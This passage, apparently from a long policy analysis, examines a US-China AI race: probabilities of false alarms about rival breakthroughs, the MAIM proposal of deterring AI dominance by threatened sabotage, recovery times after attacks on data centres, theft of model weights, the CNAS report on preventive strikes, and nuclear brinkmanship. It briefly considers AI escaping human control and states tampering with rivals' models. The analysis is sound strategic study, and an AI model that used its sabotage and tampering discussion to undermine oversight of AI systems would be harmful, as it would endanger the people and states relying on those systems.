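A single alarm would give a government far less than the 64% confidence that the declining state needed in the earlier bargaining example. It would just reach the lower threshold of 14%, which applies to a rival that sets the terms of peace, but only if the attack had less than about a 0.3% chance of going nuclear. A government that attacked on every alarm would start more than five needless wars for each one that responded to a real threat.

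A second warning sign of the same quality would raise the probability from 16% to 62%, and a third would raise it to 94%, but only if the signs were independent, which they often wouldn't be. A new national cloud service would increase chip orders, construction and power use at once, so a nervous analyst could mistake one innocent cause for three separate warnings. A well-placed source inside the laboratory would add much more evidence than another satellite picture.

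The answer also depends on what the government believed beforehand.

| Yearly chance of a near-breakthrough | Signs appear in those years | Signs appear in other years | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 2% | 50% | 10% | 9% |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 65% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 69% |

A leader who already thought a breakthrough likely could pass the 64% threshold after a single alarm, while a sceptic who saw the same evidence would need much more. Someone persuaded by Cotra's extrapolation might start with an estimate well above 20%.

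In the second row, the rival hides its work well. Alarms become less reliable, and the chance that the rival is near a breakthrough in a year without warning signs rises from 0.2% to 1.1%. A government that expected a breakthrough to end its independence might respond even to this small chance by treating weaker signs as alarms. It would then miss fewer real threats but have more false alarms.

### The dispute over thresholds

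Observing rivals' progress is especially important to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Arnold's objection, one of several to the proposal, is that states can't sensibly carry out such threats if they can't tell how advanced their rivals' projects are.

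Arnold considers chips, computing power and data centres unreliable measures of progress because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter just as much. Anthropic's figures, published over a year later, support this view. He also expects progress to come in bursts too fast for analysts to interpret, and to be spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying creates further dangers because an agent sent to check on a rival's progress can also steal the rival's work. A state that feared sabotage would have good reason to spread false information that made its AI look weaker.

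Arnold also warns that mere suspicion of a breakthrough could set off the reciprocal fear Schelling described, with data centres in place of missiles.

Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND warned that a state with poor intelligence might sabotage a rival too early. Part of the problem is that the rival has to know roughly which threshold it must not cross, and the state threatening sabotage has to know when the rival has crossed it.

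Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They propose drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to research in which AI assists people. They don't think the line has to be precise. American generals, for example, have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no state has taken down the American power grid. The critic David Abecassis argues that autonomous research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years, which would leave enough time to intervene. They also expect agreed inspections to supplement spying eventually.

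The uncertainty would exist without MAIM, but a policy of sabotage makes it more dangerous. A government with no such policy can wait when it doubts an alarm, but one that has promised to act would make its next threat less believable by waiting.

The power grid is also a poor comparison because everyone would notice a blackout, whereas a laboratory could hand its research over to AI without changing anything that a satellite can see. The months or years that Hendrycks and Khoja count on would help only if the rival noticed when that period began.

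A recent argument about Anthropic shows that even a written threshold can be hard to judge. The company's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress that is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that is plausibly due to AI automating the research. Anthropic said in an investor filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. If Tadepalli is right that most of the acceleration has other causes, the second condition is in doubt. Full autonomy would be a clearer change, but Beijing would be trying to detect it from thousands of miles away.

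### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, co-author of the statistical study of attacks on nuclear programmes, argues in an essay for Perry World House and RAND that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. States in this "pre-AGI zone" don't know what their rivals can do, what they intend or what would provoke them, so they assume the worst. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

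Kreps expects AGI in 15 to 30 years, so the period of uncertainty could last a generation. She would rather shorten it with a faster race in which governments could observe each other's progress. She thinks AGI could also help leaders predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

The false-alarm example gives her some support. If warning signs appear in 10% of years without a breakthrough, the chance of at least one false alarm is 88% over 20 such years and only 41% over five. But a faster race would probably mean more construction, more rumours and more surprising models each year. If the yearly rate of false alarms rose to about 34%, at least one would be as likely in five fast years as in 20 slow ones.

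Leaders would also find each alarm harder to dismiss. If the race took a quarter of the time, the yearly chance of a near-breakthrough might rise from 2% to 8%, and the chance that an alarm was real might rise from 16% to 44%. Leaders would have less time to check each alarm, too.

Kreps's argument depends on governments being able to follow rivals through published test results, the scale of training and other visible signs. She suggests tracking computing power and energy use, but Anthropic's disclosures make these two measures less useful than they seemed when she wrote in 2025.

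On the other hand, the disclosures are the kind of openness she wants. OpenAI published its loss curve in November 2026, two weeks before Anthropic did. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides up its computing power. But a Chinese government that suspected deception would have no independent way to check any of these figures.

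Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the same volume, thinks speed itself is the danger because competitors cut corners. He writes that outside testing of new models had shrunk to days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. He also predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If his timeline is more accurate than Kreps's, the period of uncertainty will be short anyway, and governments have little to gain by hurrying.

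Speed alone looks like a poor remedy for false alarms. Better information would reduce them at any pace, and a slower race would give governments more time to check the rest.

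## Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is both a prediction and a recommendation, and people who argue about it often confuse the two. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that no major power will stand by while a rival turns a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They recommend that governments tell each other what they would sabotage and when, and make the resulting standoff as safe as they can.

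### How MAIM would work

Suppose one state is racing to build superintelligence. It could dominate every other state if it keeps control of the AI, and the AI could endanger everyone if it doesn't. Other states have reason to fear both outcomes, so they threaten to disable the project. The racing state then slows down because it expects to lose the project otherwise.

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can still destroy the other after suffering an attack. MAIM deters a state from racing by denying it what it wants, whereas MAD deters an attack by threatening punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore reject criticisms that hold MAIM to the standards of MAD, such as a guaranteed ability to retaliate. They instead compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is less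 convincing now, because the United States and Israel went to war with Iran five months after Hendrycks and Khoja published it.

The threats escalate in stages. A government would start with espionage to learn what its rival was building. It might then use hackers or insiders to sabotage the rival's work covertly. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks on AI infrastructure, and then to kinetic strikes on data centres, though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think such strikes would probably be unnecessary. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

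All of that is description. The recommendations are meant to keep states on the lower rungs:

- Governments should explain the ladder to each other in advance and keep discussing which projects would provoke sabotage.
- They should keep their cyber capabilities strong enough that nobody needs missiles.
- They should build data centres far from cities, and avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparation for a dash to superintelligence.
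- Eventually they should let each other verify what their data centres are doing.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal version of MAIM would need no treaty, and that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

The paper's summary says states "may threaten to sabotage" dangerous projects, but *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a version posted on the forum LessWrong, says they "may preventively sabotage" them. The difference is important because a government that has to carry out the sabotage has failed to deter its rival.

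In an IAPS essay on deterring superintelligence, Oscar Delaney separates the prediction from the advice and estimates the prediction's probability. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, Delaney gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that all three will happen.

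Delaney's first two numbers give a 42% chance of sabotage that slows AI by six months, though Delaney treats 25% as the chance that sabotage or the threat of it causes such a delay. The 17-percentage-point difference represents the cases in which China carries out effective sabotage and the United States refuses to back down. If Delaney's guesses are roughly right, this most dangerous outcome is only somewhat less likely than the one MAIM's supporters hope for.

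### What sabotage would buy

Destroying a rival's chips delays its AI development, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly the rival learns to do more with the chips it has left. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer could match this year's result next year with about a sixth of the computing power.

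Suppose an attack destroys half of a rival's computing power overnight. At sixfold a year, better algorithms make up for the loss in ln 2/ln 6 = 0.39 years, or 4.6 months, before the rival has rebuilt anything. If the attack destroys a share f, the delay in years is:

ln(1/(1 − f))/ln 6

This assumes that research continues at full speed, which is unlikely because researchers need chips for their experiments. In the model that Tadepalli uses, the speed of software progress scales with compute raised to the power of 0.45, so halving the chips would slow progress to about 73% of its previous speed. The rival would then need 6.3 months to recover.

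| Share of computing power destroyed | Delay if research continues at full speed | Delay if research slows for lack of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.6 months | 6.3 months |
| 75% | 9.3 months | 17 months |
| 90% | 15 months | 43 months |

China is six to nine months behind the United States. To delay American laboratories by that much, China would have to destroy 59% to 74% of their computing power, or 49% to 59% if the loss also slowed their research. It would also have to protect its own laboratories from retaliation, or it would gain no ground on the American ones.

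The example leaves out what either side might do after the attack. Rebuilding would shorten the delay, unless the attacker also cut off the supply of new chips. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could do that for months or years, because so few suppliers make the best AI hardware. The rival could also move chips from paying customers to its researchers, so a country that lost half its computing power might keep its most important project running at full strength.

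Other omitted factors would make the delay longer. AI now does part of the research and runs on the same chips, so an attack would also destroy some of the research labour. Some new algorithms help only in very large training runs, which the rival might no longer have enough chips to carry out.

The sixfold figure also describes past progress. A project would improve much faster during an intelligence explosion. At 36-fold a year, it would take 2.3 months to make up for losing half its chips. Sabotage could therefore cause the shortest delay when a frightened government most wanted one, though a shortage of chips might slow the explosion.

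An attacker might do more damage by making a rival doubt its own AI. Delaney suggests that China could tamper with American models, or merely claim that it had, so that the United States would hesitate to use them for military purposes. A false claim would take very little effort, but it would work only if American engineers couldn't rule out tampering. They might quickly get better at checking their models once they had a reason to.

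### Big sites, hidden sites and stolen models

The more a country concentrates its chips, the easier it is to destroy most of them. According to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, most American and Chinese data centres will be on home soil, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. But if much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen giant campuses, the military will have to plan to defend them against sabotage, hacking and conventional strikes.

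A government worried about sabotage could spread its training runs over many sites, put some of its chips underground and tighten security. These measures take time and money. Hendrycks and Khoja see this as an advantage of MAIM, because a state that has to defend its project has less left for racing, even if nobody attacks it.

But they also want states to avoid drastic hardening. Delaney writes that an American supporter of MAIM might have to recommend, among other things, stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what American laboratories are doing and disrupt it without using missiles. It is hard to imagine a president agreeing to leave the country's most valuable technology open to Chinese hackers to make China feel less afraid.

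*Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. The two aims don't strictly conflict, since terrorists are much weaker hackers than Chinese intelligence officers, but a state that stole a model might later leak or lose it.

Security could also improve for ordinary commercial reasons. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who wrote with Rendall about the risks of an AI race, point out that if covert sabotage becomes infeasible, only threats of missile strikes remain. A government would then have to accept its rival's project or threaten open war. This would be especially awkward for China, which has few if any conventional missiles that could hit data centres deep inside the United States.

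Theft further complicates deterrence by sabotage. A laboratory's most valuable possession is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief can copy them without destroying anything. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) describes persistent Chinese efforts to steal from American technology companies, including frontier AI developers, and quotes the judgement that the leading laboratories "are the security equivalent of swiss cheese". Some laboratories have probably improved their security since then.

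A state that is behind usually gains more from stealing a model than from destroying a data centre, because theft closes the gap instead of just delaying the leader. Delaney thinks China might not bother with sabotage if it could keep stealing models well into an intelligence explosion, though it might have too few chips to make full use of them. Better security would prevent both theft and covert sabotage, leaving China with worse options.

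Theft also limits what a strike can achieve, because bombing a data centre doesn't destroy stolen copies of a model held elsewhere.

### Unclear red lines

Critics often object that MAIM has no clear red lines, meaning thresholds that a rival knows it must not cross. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at the point where a laboratory hands its research over to AI, but outsiders would have trouble seeing when that had happened. According to Delaney, even if China could see everything, the United States could add a few more chips and make its training runs slightly larger each month, so that China never had an obvious moment to act.

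Delaney also points out in reply that no NATO country has told Russia exactly what a jet or drone would have to do before air defences fired at it, yet Russia is still more careful than it would be if it knew nobody would ever fire. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar argument from law, where courts enforce rules against "unreasonable" behaviour without defining it precisely. They accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" wouldn't work, but they expect regular talks to make the thresholds clearer.

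These comparisons seem too optimistic. Pilots and lawyers know roughly where the limits are because they can look at decades of earlier cases. No government has publicly sabotaged a major power's AI project for advancing too far, so governments would have to establish the limits during the first few cases, while both sides were frightened.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talking fails, a small attack can show a rival that it has gone too far. But covert sabotage is a poor way to send that message, because training runs go wrong for many ordinary reasons. A laboratory that mistook Chinese sabotage for a software bug would learn nothing about what China would tolerate.

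*Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that MAIM doesn't depend on anyone knowing who carried out an attack, because the general risk that a project will fail is enough to deter. That may be true, but an attack meant as a warning works only if the target knows who carried it out and why. The attacker would have to admit responsibility, at least privately, and that would make retaliation much easier to justify.

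### Weak incentives

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND doubt that even a believable threat would stop a determined rival. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they point out that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having an enemy wreck it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants an international halt to superintelligence, raises a similar objection.

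Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 units to a state, and its rivals have a 90% chance of stopping it. Racing is then worth 10 units on average, while giving up is worth nothing. The state should keep racing unless the sabotage would also do it more than about 11 units of harm beyond the loss of the programme.

The best reply is to give the state something to lose by racing. Hendrycks and Khoja would reserve the threat for the riskiest methods, chiefly fully autonomous AI research, and encourage safer ones. If the safer path is worth 20 to the state and racing is worth 10 on average, the state does better on the safer path. The threat then deters racing without extra punishment, as long as sabotage has a better than 80% chance of stopping the race.

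This answers the objection in principle, but the 80% requirement is hard to meet in practice because the attack has to stop the project, not just delay it by five months.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM is useful even against a rival that won't be deterred. Such a rival would have to spend heavily on defence, and it would reveal its aggressive intentions by rejecting talks and fortifying its sites. The second point is weak, because a state that fortifies its data centres for fear of an attack looks exactly like one that fortifies them to race in safety, and its rivals have already threatened to attack.

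The state making the threat might not want to carry it out either. Delaney gives several reasons why China might hold back. It might expect to catch up within months anyway, or fear American retaliation, especially if Washington had publicly promised it. Cyberattacks between rivals are already routine, but kinetic strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside normal behaviour. The United States might also assume that China was bluffing, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

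Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis also question whether governments will have the foresight to consider such drastic measures in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and military hackers don't need much foresight, because getting into rivals' technology is already their job. They also expect attitudes to change, noting that almost nobody would have taken MAD seriously in 1930.

The reply is convincing for espionage and network access. An agency can break into a data centre's systems without a view on superintelligence. But a president or general secretary would probably have to approve using that access to wreck a major project, and would have to be much more convinced of the danger than the hackers were.

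### Escalation

The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that sabotage might be mistaken for the start of a larger attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They think that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and that sabotage may be a proportionate response. But they also say that most frontier AI companies are planning for AI to take over AI research, a step they think would clearly warrant disruption. By that standard, a rival could soon claim the right to attack several American companies, and Washington would not see such an attack as self-defence.

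Their other, better answer is that the danger comes from racing to superintelligence, and that MAIM only brings some order to a conflict that would happen anyway. Without agreed steps, a frightened government might go straight to drastic action. They worry particularly about Russia, which has little AI of its own and might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Delaney likewise thinks Russia may have more reason than China to resort to sabotage.

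Whether that answer succeeds depends on what leaders would do if nobody promoted MAIM. If they were going to sabotage each other's projects anyway, it would help to agree on steps and discuss limits. But Rendall and colleagues suggest that many leaders may not believe in superintelligence, and someone would have to persuade those leaders to fear it before they threatened sabotage. Delaney lists raising China's concern about a race as a policy that a supporter of MAIM might favour. Raising that concern could create the conflict that MAIM is meant to manage.

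People who agree on all these facts could still disagree about whether MAIM is worth the risk. Delaney compares a war that goes nuclear, a negotiated slowdown under threat of sabotage, and an uninterrupted American race. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly escape human control without a long pause might accept a few strikes to get that pause. Someone who thinks the United States could probably build superintelligence safely, or who worries mainly about nuclear winter, would not.

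### The CNAS report and the bombing headlines

In the MAIM debate, China is usually the state that threatens sabotage, but the proposal that drew the most public attention in 2026 was about an American attack on China. Jacob Stokes of CNAS, a former national security staffer in the Obama administration, published *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August. He assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, and considers what would happen if China made a surprise breakthrough, perhaps through its work on robotics.

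In its published summary, CNAS recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and opening diplomatic channels with Beijing about AI. CNAS warns that the race could make military conflict more likely, but the summary does not mention striking data centres.

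According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Stokes's full report says that a state that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". It also says that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", but that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

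Stokes's report still calls for Washington to study the feasibility of diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic measures, including preventive strikes before China has AGI. Agencies would have to work out which sites to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that, as a next step, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. Stokes compared this to the early nuclear age, when policymakers had to learn how the weapons worked before they could decide what to do about them.

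The press made the proposal sound more definite as the story spread. The Star's headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), was fair, though it focused on the most extreme option. A week later, Collins (2026) left out the word "consider" in the headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Wilkins's article also joined a sentence from the report to a remark from the event, as if Stokes had written both in one passage.

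Stokes asked the government to plan for preventive strikes on a nuclear power's data centres, but did not call for bombing China. The request was still much more than a thought experiment, and critics had good reason to take it seriously.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, warned that any such strike would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He called it "the height of recklessness" to attack data centres because of how China might or might not use them in future. The recovery example supports these doubts, since a strike before China had AGI might delay it by only months, and a strike afterwards could miss copies of the model.

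Stealing the technology would make more sense, since it could remove the disadvantage without destroying anything. Stokes argues that China's own record of alleged theft would justify it, but admits that it has been decades since American intelligence was organised to steal technological secrets.

The recommended exercise is easier to defend, because leaders who have never thought about the problem might handle it worse in a crisis. The assumptions given to players would matter a great deal, though. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which players debated what would happen if China reached AGI before an American company. Their willingness to consider options that might help American AI but undermine crisis stability depended on how large and lasting they thought the advantage of being first would be. An exercise that told players China was about to gain a decisive strategic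 advantage would therefore push them towards an attack. Organisers could learn more by running it several times with different assumptions about what AGI could do.

Chinese commentators reacted angrily, but not all of them treated the report as American policy. *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary on 华侨网, a Chinese-language site in Canada, acknowledged that a think tank doesn't speak for the government but complained that such talk poisons the atmosphere. A similar piece on the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), accused Stokes of using a technology that doesn't exist yet to justify attacking civilian infrastructure.

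Shanghai's state broadcaster took the talk of attacking data centres as a sign of American weakness. In 看看新闻全球眼's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), Peng Jiahao, an AI researcher in the city, attributed it to American anxiety. The broadcaster also said that CNAS had proposed carrying out strikes, which goes further than what Stokes wrote.

Hu Xijin, the former chief editor of the state-run *Global Times*, wrote in response that if the United States attacked Chinese data centres, China would fire missiles at the American mainland and not limit its retaliation to the Asia-Pacific region, according to a Taiwanese report, 三立新聞網's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*. Hu doesn't decide what China would do, but he made this public threat over a proposal merely to study strikes, which is some evidence for the critics who expect threats of sabotage to escalate.

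## Nuclear threats as a means of stopping a rival's AI project

A state that is losing the AI race may still have nuclear forces that its rival can't destroy. Russia and China could each kill millions of Americans, however far ahead American AI was. How much that power would help the lagging state depends mainly on what it demands.

### What a lagging state could demand

A nuclear-armed state that is behind in AI could threaten nuclear war unless the leader shuts down its most advanced project. It could promise nuclear retaliation for any attack on its own data centres, which might give it time to catch up. Or it could let the leader build whatever it likes, and threaten retaliation only if the leader uses its AI to conquer other states or dictate to them.

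A nuclear threat meant to deter conquest is the easiest to believe, because a government about to lose its independence has less to lose by fighting. The government also doesn't need to know how far the rival's research has got. But a rival that leads in AI could exploit its lead in small steps, such as taking over markets or hacking networks, none of which would be worth a nuclear war. The threat also works only while the government's arsenal can survive a first strike. A government that expects AI to expose its missiles within a year or two might therefore demand a halt to the rival's project now, while it can still retaliate.

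A threat to use nuclear weapons to protect data centres is harder to believe, because an attack on one might kill very few people, and the country attacked would risk its own destruction by responding with nuclear weapons. The threat is more plausible if the attack is very large or if the data centres also serve the armed forces.

Demanding a halt is the hardest of all, because it is compellence. The state making the threat has to set a deadline and act if the project continues past it, whereas a state practicing deterrence can wait for its rival to move first. If American laboratories kept working past the deadline, China would have to decide whether to start a nuclear crisis.

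A demand to stop is also easier to accept before a laboratory hands its research over to AI, when it would give up fairly little by agreeing not to. Once it has done so, a president would have to switch off a working project on a foreign government's orders, after companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI.

The halt would also have to last. A laboratory could move a copy of its model and carry on in secret, so China would have to place inspectors inside American companies or keep up the threat for years. A one-sided halt of nine months could wipe out the American lead. Washington would want China to stop as well, and would worry that giving in once would invite further demands.

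### How much risk a state will run

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 observation that a rival may not believe a threat of all-out nuclear war because carrying it out would be so dangerous. Thomas Schelling's answer was brinkmanship, or pressing a rival by deliberately raising the risk of war for both sides. A government that would never choose nuclear war might still put its missiles on alert, knowing that this makes an accident or a panicked decision more likely. The threat is then a 5% or 10% chance of disaster, which is easier to believe than a promise to start a war that would destroy the government's own country.

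Let S be what a state loses by backing down, L what it loses in a nuclear war, and r the risk of war if it stands firm. Backing down costs S for certain. Standing firm costs rL on average, assuming that the rival gives way if there is no war. The state should therefore stand firm as long as:

r < S/L

This is the most risk a state should accept. If it thinks the rival might not give way even then, its limit is lower.

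Suppose each side would lose 100 in a nuclear war. The laggard would lose 30 by accepting the leader's AI project, and the leader would lose 20 by stopping it, so the laggard will accept up to a 30% risk of war and the leader up to 20%. If both know this, and the risk rises the longer neither gives way, the leader should back down at once because the laggard can outlast it. The crisis then ends with almost no risk of war.

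Suppose the leader wrongly thinks the laggard's limit is 10%, perhaps because it assumes that Chinese officials don't take superintelligence seriously. It will wait for the laggard to give in. When the risk passes 10%, the leader learns that it was wrong, but not by how much, and it may hold on until the risk reaches 20% before backing down. Both countries will then have run a risk of nuclear war of up to 20% for a result they could have had at the start.

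The laggard can also misjudge the leader's limit. If it thinks the limit is 40%, it never makes a demand that would have succeeded. If it thinks the limit is 5%, it may start a crisis it expects to win in a day.

When both sides underestimate each other's resolve, the total risk of war can rise above both sides' limits. Suppose each day of the crisis carries a 5% risk of war. Risks already survived no longer count, so each side considers only whether one more day is worthwhile. The leader will hold out if it thinks the laggard has more than about a 21% chance of giving way that day, while the laggard needs only about a 12% chance that the leader will. If each keeps putting the other's chance at 25% a day, neither gives way, and the total risk of war reaches 40% after ten days. They would avoid this if they lowered their estimates as the days passed, but a political leader who has publicly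 called the other side's threat a bluff may be slow to do so.

The stakes depend on what each government believes about AI. A laggard that would lose 30 if superintelligence arrived, but is only half sure that it will, has an expected stake of 15 and can no longer outlast the leader. It would have to be at least two-thirds sure to do so. The laggard could also ask for less, such as a six-month pause in both countries. The leader might then lose 5 rather than 20 by agreeing, and would have much less reason to resist.

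### Cuba, October 1962

In 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) explains that he didn't expect a nuclear crisis because he thought the missiles would be ready before the Americans noticed them. When American aircraft photographed the sites, President Kennedy demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles, blockaded the island and prepared to invade. American forces raised their alert level on 22 October, and raised it again to DEFCON 2, the second-highest level, on the night of the 24th.

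By the morning of 25 October, Khrushchev had decided that he couldn't keep the missiles in Cuba without going to war. He expected an invasion and thought that fighting in Cuba would become nuclear. Preparations for a conventional invasion played a part in his decision to withdraw, but DEFCON 2, the most explicit nuclear signal of the crisis, did not, because news of it hadn't yet reached Moscow.

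Khrushchev then demanded more as war seemed less imminent, much as the formula suggests. When he heard about DEFCON 2, he asked only for a promise not to invade Cuba. When the Americans still didn't attack, he decided he had time to ask for more, and demanded that they also remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy made the promise publicly and agreed privately to remove the missiles. Both leaders made concessions because they feared a war between their countries.

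The crisis also shows how poorly leaders control the risk they create. On 27 October, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer talked him out of it. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) notes that at least one nuclear crisis depended on one person's judgement, which no head of state controlled.

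Kennedy later put the odds that the Soviets would have gone to war at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. If Kennedy had knowingly accepted a one-in-three risk of nuclear war, the formula would imply that he valued removing the missiles at no less than a third of the loss from such a war. That is hard to believe, because Downes and Glaser report that he thought the damage would far exceed the stakes. More probably, the risk built up through steps that each seemed reasonable at the time, or Kennedy's estimate was too high.

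A country behind in AI would be in a weaker position than Kennedy was in the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union and overwhelming conventional strength around Cuba, so it could have removed the missiles by force. The missiles were also new, few and easy to count as they left. Khrushchev could return to the situation of a few months earlier, and the crisis was over in weeks. A country demanding that the United States stop AI research would have none of these advantages, though, like Kennedy, it could privately offer a concession to make it easier for the other side to give in.

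### How often nuclear threats have worked

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, found that nuclear states are no better than others at getting their way through threats. Their fullest account, the chapter *Standoffs* in their 2017 book, covers 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand without the challenger having to use force.

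Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 32% for challengers without them. Nuclear challengers succeeded only 16% of the time against targets without nuclear weapons. After adjusting for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimated success rates of 29% for nuclear challengers and 41% for the rest. That difference is too uncertain to show that nuclear weapons hurt a challenger's chances, but it gives no sign that they help.

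Harder demands do not seem to explain why nuclear states' threats fail. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that 51% of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or who governed a country, compared with 72% of other states' demands. Several of the failed threats were over fairly small matters. For example, North Korea refused to release the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968, although doing so would hardly have affected its security.

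Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear threats fail because the weapons can't capture territory or free hostages, because using them would turn much of the world against the attacker, and because the challenger's survival is rarely at stake. These reasons apply only partly to AI. A state that wants to stop an AI project doesn't have to capture anything, and nuclear weapons can easily destroy buildings. The state might also think its survival was at stake. As Downes and Glaser note, Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear threats could give a state leverage if the stakes were exceedingly high or its conventional forces were too weak, though they consider such cases extremely rare. A Chinese government that thought the United States was a year away from superintelligence would meet both conditions.

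*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013), by contrast, found that in crises between nuclear-armed states, the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. The study covered 20 crises, divided into 52 pairings of states, and adjusted for conventional strength, second-strike capability and the stakes. A later version of the analysis, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, found that the state with the larger arsenal was over ten times more likely to achieve its basic goals.

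Kroenig's reasoning fits the brinkmanship formula, because a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war has a smaller L and can accept more risk. If better missile defences halved the leader's loss in the earlier example, it would accept a risk of up to 40% instead of 20%, and would outlast the laggard. AI could therefore weaken a laggard's nuclear threats long before it made a disarming strike possible, provided the leader believed it could halve the damage.

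The two sides have criticised each other's data at length. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig objected that Sechser had built the dataset of threats himself and that other scholars hadn't yet tested it. Sechser and Fuhrmann answer that about 85% of the crises in the older database that Kroenig prefers contain no coercive threat. That database counts a 1964 operation in the Congo as an American success and a Soviet defeat. In that operation, Belgian paratroopers used American aircraft to rescue hostages, and the Soviet Union only denounced the rescue.

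Duck of Minerva's *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* pointed out that the stronger and weaker nuclear powers in Kroenig's 20 crises won about equally often. His finding that the stronger power tends to win appears only after statistical adjustment. Higgins, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed the data and found that the result depended heavily on the classification of cases and the choice of model. Even the Cuban missile crisis is difficult to classify, and Kyle Beardsley, a reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, used it to show how much can depend on which state a researcher labels the "challenger".

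The critics seem to have the stronger argument, because twenty crises are very few for a model with several variables and the 52 pairings aren't independent of each other. But the disagreement may also come from treating very different events as alike, as *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests.

Both datasets also have a more basic limitation, which is that they mostly record threats and crises in which nobody mentioned nuclear weapons. By Downes and Glaser's count, only 12% of the threats by nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, and 17% of Kroenig's cases, involved a nuclear threat meant to compel. They looked for every such threat since 1945 and found ten. Three succeeded at least partly:

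- the American threat to drop more atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, although the Soviet invasion of Manchuria also contributed to Japan's surrender
- the American threat over Cuba in 1962
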